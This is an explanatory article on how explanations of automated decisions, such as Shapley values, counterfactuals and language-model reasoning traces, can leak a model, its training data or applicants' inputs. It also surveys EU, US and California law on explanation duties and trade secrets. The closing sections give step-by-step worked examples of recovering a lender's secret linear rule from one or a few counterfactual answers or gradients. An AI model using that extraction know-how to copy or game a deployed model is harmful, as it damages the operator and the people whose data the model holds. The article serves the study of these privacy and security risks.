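# Explaining AI decisions without leaking models, data or reasoning

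## What an explanation of an AI decision discloses

An explanation of an AI decision is information about why a model produced a particular result. Lenders, employers and public agencies use machine learning models to assess applications, and many of these models have too many interacting parts for anyone to see directly why they produced a given result. Explainable AI researchers develop methods that provide reasons, and the law requires decision makers to give reasons in some settings, such as consumer credit. An *explanation interface* is any part of a service that returns reasons for an output along with the output.

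An explanation of an AI decision also discloses information about the model and the people whose records it has handled. A recipient can use this information to copy the model, work out what somebody else submitted, or shape an application so that it passes. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) measured how much predictions and explanations together reveal about whether a record was in the training data. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a "systematization of knowledge", which is a kind of survey in security research, compared 25 studies of attacks that use explanations.

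### From a bare refusal to the full rule

For example, a bank might refuse a person's loan application. The bank's model computes a risk score from features of the application, such as income and the length of the loan, and the bank refuses everyone whose score is above a threshold. The least the bank can disclose is the decision itself. Even that is of some use to an outsider who can apply many times with different details, because each answer shows which side of the *decision boundary* those details fall on. This boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision changes.

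A short list of main reasons discloses more than the bare decision. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) provides lenders with sample refusal letters in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, including a checklist of about two dozen reasons, such as "Length of employment" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income". The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. The applicant learns which few features mattered most, and sometimes in which direction, but not how much they mattered or where the limit lies. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out that such a list works by highlighting some features and withholding the others, and that lenders face a tension between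 making it useful and keeping the model hidden.

A *feature attribution* gives every feature a number for its contribution to the result. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a list of reasons as a set of features without values, commonly produced by computing an attribution and keeping the few features with the highest numbers. The full attribution therefore contains the list, plus the weights and the features that the list left out.

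The best-known attributions are *Shapley values*, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought into machine learning under the name SHAP. The method assigns each feature a share of the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. Suppose the average risk is 30%, this applicant's is 70%, and the model uses only two features, the length of the loan and the balance of the applicant's account. Knowing only the length moves the estimate from 30% to 50%, knowing only the balance moves it to 40%, and knowing both moves it to 70%. The length adds 20 points if it is considered first and 30 if it is considered second, for an average of 25. The balance adds 10 points if first and 20 if second, for an average of 15. With more features, the method averages over every possible order.

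The two contributions, 25 and 15, add up to the gap of 40, and they do so by design. *Local accuracy*, one of the conditions that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out for the method, is

φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x),

where φ₀ is the baseline, φ₁ to φ_d are the contributions of the d features and f(x) is the model's output for applicant x. This matters for disclosure. A bank that withholds the score but releases the baseline and the complete list of exact Shapley values has released the score too, since anyone can do the addition.

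LIME, another attribution method, fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs for inputs near the one being explained, and reports the simple model's weights. Gradient methods, common for neural networks, compute how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. For an image, this produces a map of the pixels the output is most sensitive to. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), attribution with SHAP or LIME has become close to a default in credit risk, and a growing line of work uses language models to turn the attributions into prose because neither loan officers nor applicants read lists of numbers.

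A letter explaining a decision can disclose more than the Shapley values it is based on. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, used a language model to generate such letters for refused applicants in a German credit dataset. One letter gives the applicant's estimated risk (70%), the length of the requested loan (48 months), the average length among approved applicants (around 18 months) and the range in which the applicant's account balance falls. The average among approved applicants is a statistic about other people that no Shapley value contains. The language model also received every feature of the applicant's profile and the threshold for refusal.

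A *counterfactual explanation* describes a nearby input that would have received a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, using the example of an applicant who was denied a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with £45,000. A counterfactual changes some variables and holds the others constant to get a different score. Ideally the change is as small as possible, giving the "closest possible world" with the other outcome. An attribution shows how much income mattered, while a counterfactual gives a point on the other side of the decision boundary. If that point is the closest one, the boundary runs right beside it. The counterfactual doesn't include the weights, however, so neither explanation contains the other.

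A counterfactual must also lead to approval if the applicant acts on it, which a true reason need not do. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing with assets over the $100,000 limit and a home of its own, either of which bars admission. A language model asked to explain the refusal cited only the assets, so a family that followed the explanation would be refused again over the home. In six of the seven rule systems that Arunkumar V examined, 95% to 100% of denials with two or more reasons could not be reversed by acting on any single correct reason. An explanation that would have helped this family must therefore disclose both rules.

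The most complete explanation a decision maker can give is the full rule. Some models are simple enough for that. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) lists decision trees, linear regression and rule-based systems among the models that people can understand directly. Anyone who has the rule can compute the outcome for any applicant without asking the bank. For a more complex model, the bank can publish a *global surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the complex one across all inputs.

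### Reasoning traces and streaming

A language model that assesses an application can produce an account of a different kind. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) represents its response as a sequence (s₁, s₂, …, s_k, a), in which each s is an intermediate step and a is the final answer. The text of the steps is the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on AI in mobile networks, expresses the order of events as

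p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) · p(y | x, t).

The model first generates a trace, then generates the answer from the input and the trace. SHAP and LIME explain a prediction after the model has made it. A trace comes before the answer, so it may have helped to cause that answer. Whether it did is a question of *faithfulness*, the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what produced the output. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments in which the model sometimes used the intermediate text and sometimes did not.

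A reasoning trace is free text, so it can repeat anything the model was given, whereas an attribution contains only one number per feature. According to *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026), traces may contain confidential operator instructions, safety policies and private contextual information. Traces also show how a model works through a problem, and a competitor can train another model on them, a practice known as *distillation*.

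Partly for such reasons, large providers withhold the raw text. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns the raw trace of a Claude model. Customers can request a *reasoning summary*, written by a different model, or receive an empty field, which is the default on many recent models. In both cases the response includes an *encrypted reasoning block*, a copy of the full trace that customers cannot read but send back with their next request so that the model can continue its reasoning. Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as a reason for the summaries. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, with summaries on request and encrypted items, and the usage figures show the exact length of the hidden trace. But anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can see the raw trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought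 in gpt-oss* advises developers who use this open model to keep the raw trace from end users.

Many services *stream* their text, sending an answer piece by piece while the model is still producing it. Anthropic's *Streaming messages* documents a format in which fragments of the reasoning summary, if the customer has asked for one, arrive before fragments of the answer. The size and arrival time of each fragment can reveal information even when encryption hides the words. A leak through size, timing or counts instead of content is called a *side channel*. The length of a hidden reasoning trace can leak information in the same way.

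### What can leak

Two of the things an explanation can put at risk are the model's parameters and its decision rules. Parameters are the numbers set by training, such as the weight of each feature in a linear model. Decision rules describe how the model behaves with those numbers, for instance that it rejects any loan above a certain multiple of income. An applicant who wants to game the system needs one or two rules, while a competitor wants all of the model's behaviour. Building a copy of a model from its answers is called *model extraction*. A usual measure of its success is *fidelity*, the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same decision as the original.

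An explanation can expose data about the people whose records trained the model, often earlier customers. In *membership inference*, an attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data. This is sensitive when membership itself reveals something, as it would for a model trained only on borrowers who defaulted. An explanation can also expose data about the person the decision concerns. *Input reconstruction* uses the explanation to recover what that person submitted, and it can work even if their data was never used for training.

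Finally, a provider of language models can reveal its reasoning methods through the models' reasoning traces. Research covers these assets unevenly. Of the 25 studies in the survey by Oksuz and colleagues, 13 concern model extraction, nine membership inference, and four the recovery of records or hidden attributes, with one study counted twice. The survey found little mature work on explanations of text or explanations produced by language models.

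### Marginal leakage

A bare decision already leaks something, so the success of an attack that uses an explanation does not by itself show what the explanation contributed. *Marginal leakage* is the success of the attack with the explanation minus its success without it, with everything else held fixed. Oksuz and colleagues write it as

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q).

A is the attacker and M is the measure of success. The attacker has the ordinary output o, the explanation e, some background knowledge K and a budget of queries Q. Suppose that with 1,000 queries an attacker can copy the bank's model with 85% fidelity from decisions alone, and with 93% fidelity once the bank adds counterfactuals. The marginal leakage is then 8 percentage points. Reporting only the 93% would overstate how much the explanations leak, because the decisions alone already allow 85% fidelity. The marginal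 leakage also depends on o, since an explanation adds less when the service already returns precise scores.

Many published results do not isolate this difference, because the studies introduced a better attack together with the explanation. In a 2024 study that the survey examines, Liu and colleagues attacked image classifiers by disturbing the regions of a picture that an explanation marked as most or least relevant and tracking how the model's confidence fell. The attack was far better at membership inference than older ones, but a version that divided up the picture without any explanation also improved on them substantially, so some of the gain came from querying the model many times about each picture. In other studies, the optimiser, the design of the copy or the attacker's data changed along with the explanation. A 2022 study by Yan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing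 one attack design with and without explanations, and found gains of between 1.25 and 9.25 percentage points on four image datasets.

Query counts are an inconsistent measure of the effort an attack takes. One request for a SHAP explanation can trigger many evaluations of the model on the server, and one gradient can return thousands of numbers, yet a study may count either as a single query. Attacks from different families also can't be ranked by their scores, because a fidelity of 93% and a membership score of 0.93 measure different things.

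### Five ways to obtain an explanation

Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five ways an attacker can obtain an explanation. The most obvious is to send a query to the service, which returns the explanation. Most extraction attacks that use counterfactuals work this way, and the operator can respond at the interface by returning less information or limiting queries.

An attacker can also derive an explanation from ordinary answers by collecting decisions, training a substitute model on them and computing the attribution on the substitute. Switching off the explanation interface does not stop this. Similarly, *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* presents models that generate synthetic reasoning traces from a target model's questions and answers, optionally using its reasoning summaries.

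Sometimes an attacker obtains a legitimate explanation that the bank sent to a customer, either through a breach or interception or because the customer shared it. In a 2022 attack by Luo and colleagues, the attacker first submitted made-up records or their own to learn how Shapley values relate to features, then applied that knowledge to explanations about other customers. Limits on queries help little here, since the damage comes from a stored document. The bank has to protect the explanation as it would the application itself.

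Insiders such as developers and auditors see material that customers don't, such as calculations of how much each training record influenced the model. When an organisation publishes a summary of the whole model, such as a global surrogate, anyone can study it indefinitely without making queries that the organisation could count, and the organisation cannot recall it.

None of these routes is specific to one type of explanation. The survey includes attackers who received Shapley values from the service, others who derived them, and others who took them from other people's reports. Before a bank can judge whether SHAP is safe, it has to know who can get the values and how.

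### Why "black box" is too coarse

Security researchers traditionally call an attack *black-box* if the attacker cannot see inside the model and *white-box* if the attacker can. Once explanations are included, the black-box label covers services that disclose very different amounts. It applies to a service that returns only "refused", to one that adds a counterfactual, and to one that returns the full gradient but keeps its parameters secret. If the model is linear, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single answer from the last service discloses the weights it was supposed to keep secret. Oksuz and colleagues therefore record what the attacker knows about the model separately from what the interface returns.

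They also ask studies to name three roles: the caller who sends the query, the data subject whose record the explanation describes, and the adversary. An applicant who probes the bank's model with variations of their own application fills all three. In the attack by Luo and colleagues, the adversary was the caller only while learning how the explanations behaved, and the data subjects were other customers who had requested their own results. Separating the roles shows whom a safeguard protects. Training with *differential privacy*, a guarantee that limits how much any one record can change the distribution of what is released, protects the people in the training data. It does not by itself protect a new applicant whose explanation is obtained by an adversary.

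## What the law requires to be explained and what may be withheld

Data protection law, AI law and consumer credit law all require some decision makers, such as banks, to give reasons for their decisions, but each allows them to withhold some information. In the European Union, the leading authority on what must be explained and what may be withheld is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

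### The refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the case as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) that her finances were not good enough.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in Austria's Federal Administrative Court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her any more. It had given her only a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the court found that D&B had broken the law by failing to inform her, or at least by failing to explain properly why it could not. The decision became final, but when CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce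 it, the city refused, saying D&B had done enough, although D&B had told her nothing new since the ruling.

CK then sued in the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what D&B had to hand over. According to the expert, this included CK's data, the mathematical formula behind the score, the value D&B had assigned to her for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores D&B had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answers. Together, these disclosures come close to revealing the full rule, and the list adds information about other people.

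The Vienna court wanted a way to check the explanation because the score D&B had sent CK showed very good credit standing, yet for the phone contract she had been assessed as unable to afford €10 a month. The court reasoned that if a person could not test an explanation, a company could give a false one and the right to receive it would be worthless. It asked the Court of Justice what EU law required.

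### What the GDPR requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

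Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The *controller*, the organisation that determines why and how personal data are processed, must provide this information. D&B had not itself refused the contract, but the Court had held in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (2023) that producing a score can already be an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it.

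The Court held that the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, which lawyers had disputed for years. It derived the content of the right from its purpose, which is to let people understand the reasons for a decision so that they can contest it. The controller must therefore give a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to tell which of their data the controller used.

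According to the Court, neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. Most recipients could do nothing with a formula, so this objection would apply even if the formula were public. The Court also ruled that a model's complexity does not relieve the controller of its duty to explain.

The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It dealt separately with each part of CK's wish to check D&B's account. Under the general right of access in Article 15, she could check whether the data about her were correct. That right also covers the credit profile D&B had produced for the phone operator. If the actual assessment differed from the score D&B had sent her, D&B had to explain how it had reached the actual result.

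### Counterfactual information without the algorithm

The Court noted, citing guidelines from European data protection authorities, that a controller does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. It suggested that the Vienna court could accept as sufficient an explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result.

This is counterfactual information. If D&B told CK that she would have passed with two more years at her address, it would reveal a point on the other side of the model's decision boundary. An outsider who collects enough such points can build a copy of the model. A company can therefore comply with the judgment without disclosing its algorithm and still reveal part of how the algorithm behaves.

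The Court only suggested this form of explanation, though. It said that a national court "could, inter alia" find it adequate, so other forms may also be acceptable. It also did not say how precise the explanation must be. The phrase "the extent to which" suggests an amount and not merely a direction, but it is unclear whether a range, such as "one to three years", would be enough. A range would be more secure because it reveals the decision boundary less exactly.

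The right also gives less access than most extraction attacks rely on. It belongs to a person a controller has made a decision about, and the GDPR's recitals, which guide its interpretation, describe it as a right to be exercised "at reasonable intervals". The judgment does not oblige a company to run a service that answers unlimited hypothetical applications. A bank could instead send one letter explaining each real decision, which would give an attacker far less information than an open explanation interface. People could still gather more information by pooling their letters, since a company with millions of customers sends many.

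### When a company claims a trade secret

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive (Directive 2016/943) sets three conditions for a trade secret. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible in the relevant trade, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and the person who lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily meet all three. Austrian law went further and, as a general rule, denied people access to their own data where that access would compromise a business or trade secret.

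The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not let a member state fix in advance how far secrecy limits what a person receives. Secrecy can justify withholding information, but only after the interests in the individual case have been weighed. According to the GDPR's recitals, protecting trade secrets should not lead to a refusal to provide any information at all.

A controller that believes an explanation would contain trade secrets must give the material to the data protection authority or the court. That body, rather than the controller, weighs the interests and decides whether the person may see all of the material or only part of it. The same procedure applies if the material contains other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores might have.

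The judgment leaves open which rights the applicant has during this closed review. The Vienna court had asked which rights CK must have if officials can see the material and she cannot. It cited Article 9 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which lets courts restrict access to documents and hearings to a limited number of people, including at least one natural person from each party and the parties' lawyers. That provision covers litigation about stolen or misused secrets. The Court of Justice instead relied on its own case law on personal data in evidence, and did not specify a minimum that the applicant must always receive.

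Companies also cannot count on trade-secret law to protect decision rules once their explanations have revealed them, an issue that did not arise in the case. Article 3 of the Directive allows people to discover a secret by observing or testing a publicly available product, unless a valid legal duty forbids it. It is unclear whether this rule covers collecting a hosted model's answers and explanations, which a provider's terms of use may prohibit.

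### Two further duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems by risk, and its explanation duties concern systems it classes as high-risk. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the European leasing federation, confirms that these include systems for evaluating individuals' creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, who uses it.

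Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly, and to supply instructions with it. A software company that sells a credit-scoring system to a bank would have to give the bank this information, but Article 13 doesn't directly entitle a refused applicant to anything.

Article 86, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, requires the deployer to explain a decision to the person affected under three conditions. The decision must be based on the output of a system listed in the Act's Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. It must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main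 elements of the decision.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers cases that Article 22 of the GDPR may miss. If a loan officer considers a model's score and then refuses the loan, the decision may not be "solely" automated, but it is still based on the system's output. Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but has no equivalent to the Court's suggestion of explaining how different data would have changed the result. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR remains the main route for fully automated decisions.

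The Act was generally to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and amended it. The amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Article 13, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted to tie the start to the availability of standards, but Parliament and Council insisted on fixed dates. As of December 2026, no provider is yet bound by Article 13. The delay also covers the deployer's duty in Article 26(11) to inform people that a high-risk system is involved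 in decisions about them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

The European Commission's *Article 86*, a page based on the amended text, places the article in Chapter IX, under "Remedies", and the amendment did not postpone that chapter. Formally, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed Article 6(2), the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk. The amendment does not resolve whether Article 86 simply refers to the existing Annex III list, or whether no system on that list is legally high-risk until December 2027, which would leave the right with nothing to apply to until then.

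Another transitional rule could weaken the right even after 2027. For high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates, the amended Article 111(2) applies the Act to operators only if the system's design later changes significantly. Deployers count as operators, so on a literal reading, a bank that keeps using an unchanged scoring system from 2025 would never owe an explanation under Article 86. Cuatrecasas adds that a single lawfully marketed unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

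For now, someone refused a loan in the EU has a stronger claim to an explanation under the GDPR. That could also change, because a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August 2026, according to *AI Act*, a law firm's overview (Kowalski, 2026).

### Credit refusals in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have required American lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, close an account, worsen its terms or decline to raise a limit. The lender must send the applicant a statement of specific reasons, or tell the applicant how to get one, whether a person or a model made the decision.

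The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) collects the wording of these rules. Telling an applicant that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not specific enough. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered and must include every factor that was a principal reason. If the real reason is not on the sample form, the lender may not tick the closest item instead. Regulation B's official commentary gives the example of "age of automobile", which a lender must disclose even if the applicant cannot see how a car's age relates to creditworthiness.

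These rules have no exception for trade secrets, so a lender cannot omit a principal reason to keep it from competitors. The model is protected because the lender has to name only the main factors. It does not have to tell a refused borrower how much lower their debt would have had to be. EU law can require a company to disclose more about its model, and it gives the company a formal procedure for objecting.

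If the lender used a credit score in its refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose that score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. The lender must still give the statement of reasons required under ECOA.

The CFPB's guidance on how all this applies to AI is no longer in force. Circular 2022-03 said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that the attribution methods many lenders use only approximate the model, and that the lender must be able to validate the approximation. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) covered the use of the sample forms by lenders with AI or complex credit models. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the agency withdrew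 67 documents in total. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final.

The duty to give specific reasons did not depend on the circulars, and both ECOA and Regulation B still impose it. The CFPB's 2026 amendments to Regulation B concerned disparate impact (policies that are neutral on their face but disadvantage a protected group), special-purpose credit programmes and deadlines for small-business lending, according to Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026). Lenders no longer have an official statement that black-box models get no special treatment, but the text on which the CFPB based that conclusion remains.

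The CFPB may have since changed its position. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column by the head of a company that sells risk-management tools to mortgage lenders, reports a new "Circular 2026-03" dated 5 May 2026. The circular it describes is nearly identical to the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so the column may have confused the two. A lender would need to check the CFPB's own text before relying on the column.

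### California's security exception

California's rules are closer to the European ones. In 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency adopted regulations on automated decision-making under the state's consumer privacy act. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, education, jobs or healthcare. A business must tell people in advance that it uses such technology and, on request, explain the logic behind the output and how it used that output in the decision. The regulations as adopted give businesses already using the technology until 1 January 2027 to comply.

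They also explicitly allow a business to withhold trade secrets and information that would compromise its ability to detect security incidents, resist fraud and other illegal acts, or keep people physically safe. Regulation B has no such exception for its statement of reasons. A Californian business decides for itself, at least initially, what the exceptions cover, whereas a European company has to put the disputed material before an authority or a court. Although the rules mention lending, they matter less for banks because the privacy act exempts personal information that falls under federal financial privacy law.

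### Whether the duties reach a reasoning trace

None of these laws mentions reasoning traces, and it is unsettled how they apply when a language model assesses an application. The closest guidance is the Court's statement that a detailed description of all the steps is not a proper explanation, so a bank that sent a refused applicant twenty pages of trace would not meet its duty under Article 15(1)(h). A short summary would be easier to read, but it must still describe the procedure actually applied, and a model's trace does not always reflect what produced its answer. US lenders face the same difficulty, because the reasons they state must be the factors they actually considered.

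An applicant might still obtain the trace through Article 15, which also gives people access to their personal data. In CK's case, the Court treated a credit profile that the company had generated itself as part of that data. A remark in a trace that an applicant's income looks unstable is arguably personal data too. If so, the applicant could ask for at least those passages, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other people's rights. This argument seems sound, but the Court has not had to apply it to a language model.

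If the bank builds its assessment on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, it has no full reasoning trace to disclose, because both companies withhold it. Article 13 might eventually require someone to supply more, but the duty will fall on the provider that puts the high-risk credit system on the market, which may not be the company that trained the underlying model. That provider could also try to make the output interpretable without any trace.

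Regulators can demand more than applicants can. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, may order operators to give it access to their AI systems, explain them, and retain data it needs. That wording is broad enough to include traces. The power mainly covers systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and Cuatrecasas lists financial institutions under sectoral rules among the exclusions, so a bank's own credit assistant would probably not be covered.

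### The dispute over how much to disclose

Consumer organisations want these duties read broadly. BEUC, the European federation of such groups, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who cannot see why an algorithm turned them down cannot challenge an unfair, discriminatory or mistaken decision, and that the organisations using the algorithms escape scrutiny. The American notice duty has similar aims. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they knew they would have to explain their decisions, and applicants to correct errors or improve their credit once they knew the reasons. It also expected the notices to improve competition between lenders.

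CK's experience also supports the argument that people need enough detail to notice when an explanation is false. D&B sent her a favourable score even though she had been refused, and this contradiction revealed that its explanation was false. If the score had matched the refusal, she would have had no way to tell whether a statement about "equal weighting" was true.

Companies have good reasons to keep their models secret. A credit agency's scoring method is much of what it has to sell, and a rival that obtained it would save the cost of developing one. Applicants who know the rules can tailor their applications to them without becoming more likely to repay. Checking one person's score may also require disclosing the scores of other people, who never agreed to that. The most revealing material is often of little use to an applicant, and D&B's formula would have been less useful to CK than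 to a competitor.

That last point removes much of the conflict over formulas and is consistent with the Court's insistence on intelligible explanations. The conflict is harder to avoid with counterfactuals. "You needed €300 more a month" is more useful to an applicant than "income too low", but it is also more useful to someone trying to copy the model or get round it. A court balancing the interests in explanation and secrecy therefore cannot assume that a more useful explanation is also safer to disclose.

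The EU addresses false explanations through closed review by an authority or court, where officials can compare the company's account with the model. But this puts a heavy burden on the applicant, and few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for as long as CK has. CK won in Austria in October 2019, and more than five years later the Court of Justice had only told the Vienna court how to proceed.

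## How explanations reveal the model

The Court of Justice suggested explaining a decision by describing how different data would have changed the result. One such explanation can disclose an entire decision rule, depending on the type of model and how the company picks the alternative data.

### A lender's rule from a single answer

Suppose a lender approves a loan when

3 × income − 4 × debt ≥ 50,

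with both amounts in thousands. The lender keeps this rule secret. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 20 scores 3 × 30 − 4 × 20 = 10. The lender refuses the loan and describes the nearest application that would have passed.

If the lender measures distance in a straight line, the nearest approved point is (34.8, 13.6), where the score is exactly 50. The applicant would have to earn 4.8 more and owe 6.4 less. These changes (4.8, −6.4) are in the same ratio as the weights (3, −4). This is true of any linear rule, because the shortest path from a point to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, and so does the direction given by the weights.

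An attacker can therefore use 4.8 and −6.4 as weights. The counterfactual lies on the boundary, so the threshold is 4.8 × 34.8 − 6.4 × 13.6 = 80. The resulting copy approves an application when 4.8 × income − 6.4 × debt is at least 80. This is the lender's rule multiplied by 1.6, so it gives the same decision on every application.

The attacker could also have found the rule from the decisions alone, but more slowly. At an income of 30, the highest acceptable debt is between 0 and 25. Halving that range eight times, with one application each time, locates the limit to within 0.1. Doing the same at an income of 40 gives a second point, and the line through the two points closely approximates the boundary. The counterfactual replaces about 16 applications with one, so the marginal leakage here is a saving in queries. The saving grows with more features, since the attacker needs at least one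 boundary point per feature.

### How the choice of distance changes the leak

The lender could instead define the nearest application as the one with the smallest sum of the changes in income and debt. Cutting the debt by a thousand raises the score by 4, while adding a thousand to income raises it by only 3. The smallest change that gains the missing 40 points is therefore to cut the debt by 10 thousand, so the answer is (30, 10).

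This answer reveals much less. The attacker learns that (30, 10) is on the boundary and that debt counts at least as heavily as income, but many lines fit both facts. An applicant at (40, 25) is on the refused side of all these lines and one at (35, 4) is on the approved side, but an applicant at (50, 20) would be approved under some and refused under others.

A second counterfactual can give the attacker the lender's boundary. An applicant at (50, 40) would receive the counterfactual (50, 25), and the boundary is the line through (30, 10) and (50, 25). The attacker has to choose the second application carefully, because an applicant at (30, 25) would receive (30, 10) again and the attacker would learn nothing new.

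*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for linear models with p features. One counterfactual is enough to recover the boundary if the distance measure is differentiable, and p + 1 are enough if it is not. Straight-line distance is differentiable, so with two features, the points at a given distance from an applicant form a smooth circle, and only one line can touch the circle at any given point. If distance is measured by total change instead, the points form a diamond, and lines at many different angles can touch it at the same corner. Measuring distance by the largest single change gives a square, which has the same effect.

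The attack for these cornered distances has two steps. The first answer shows the direction in which the lender moves applicants, such as lowering only their debt. The attacker then picks p new applications that are linearly independent, including one that lies along that direction. Their counterfactuals usually give p independent points on the boundary, and solving p linear equations yields the weights and the threshold up to a common factor. A lender with 20 features would reveal its boundary in at most 21 answers. Two answers were enough in the example above, where the limit was three.

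Some lenders might prefer *robust* counterfactuals, because an applicant who falls slightly short of a point exactly on the boundary gets another refusal. A robust counterfactual lies far enough inside the approved region that every point within a chosen radius would also be approved. With a radius of 1 and straight-line distance, the lender would answer (35.4, 12.8). An attacker who knows the radius can work back to the boundary only if they also know whether the lender approved or refused the original application, since this determines the direction of the correction. Otto and colleagues therefore count one ordinary query alongside each robust counterfactual, so the total is one of each for differentiable distances and p + 1 of each for other distances. They describe this as an additional layer of privacy, but it would give the lender little protection, because a refused applicant already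 knows the decision.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The model must be linear. Logistic regression also qualifies because its probability always rises with a linear score. Every feature must be continuous and free to change, which excludes yes-or-no features and fixed ones such as age. The attacker must know the distance measure, and each counterfactual must be exactly the nearest one. If the lender rounded its answer to (35, 13), the attacker would infer weights in the ratio 5 to 7 instead of 3 to 4. The copy would be close but would get some applications wrong.

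Linear models are still common where these results matter most. According to Otto and colleagues, highly regulated fields such as banking often restrict nonlinear predictors, and regulators' emphasis on explainability favours linear ones. Sending one letter per real decision instead of running an open explanation interface may not protect a linear model's decision rule, because a single sufficiently exact letter can contain the whole rule.

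Attackers who can't choose their applications, such as people pooling their refusal letters, can also learn a lot. Otto and colleagues show how to compute the highest score that any linear rule consistent with the letters would give a new application, relative to that rule's threshold. If even that score falls short, the application is certain to be refused. The attacker can therefore predict some decisions without working out which rule the model uses.

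### Gradients

The lender's score is linear, so its gradient is the list of weights, (3, −4). The gradient doesn't include the threshold, so the attacker still has to find that from decisions. If the lender returns a probability p from a logistic regression instead of a score, the gradient equals the weights multiplied by p(1 − p). The attacker knows p and can divide by this factor to recover the weights.

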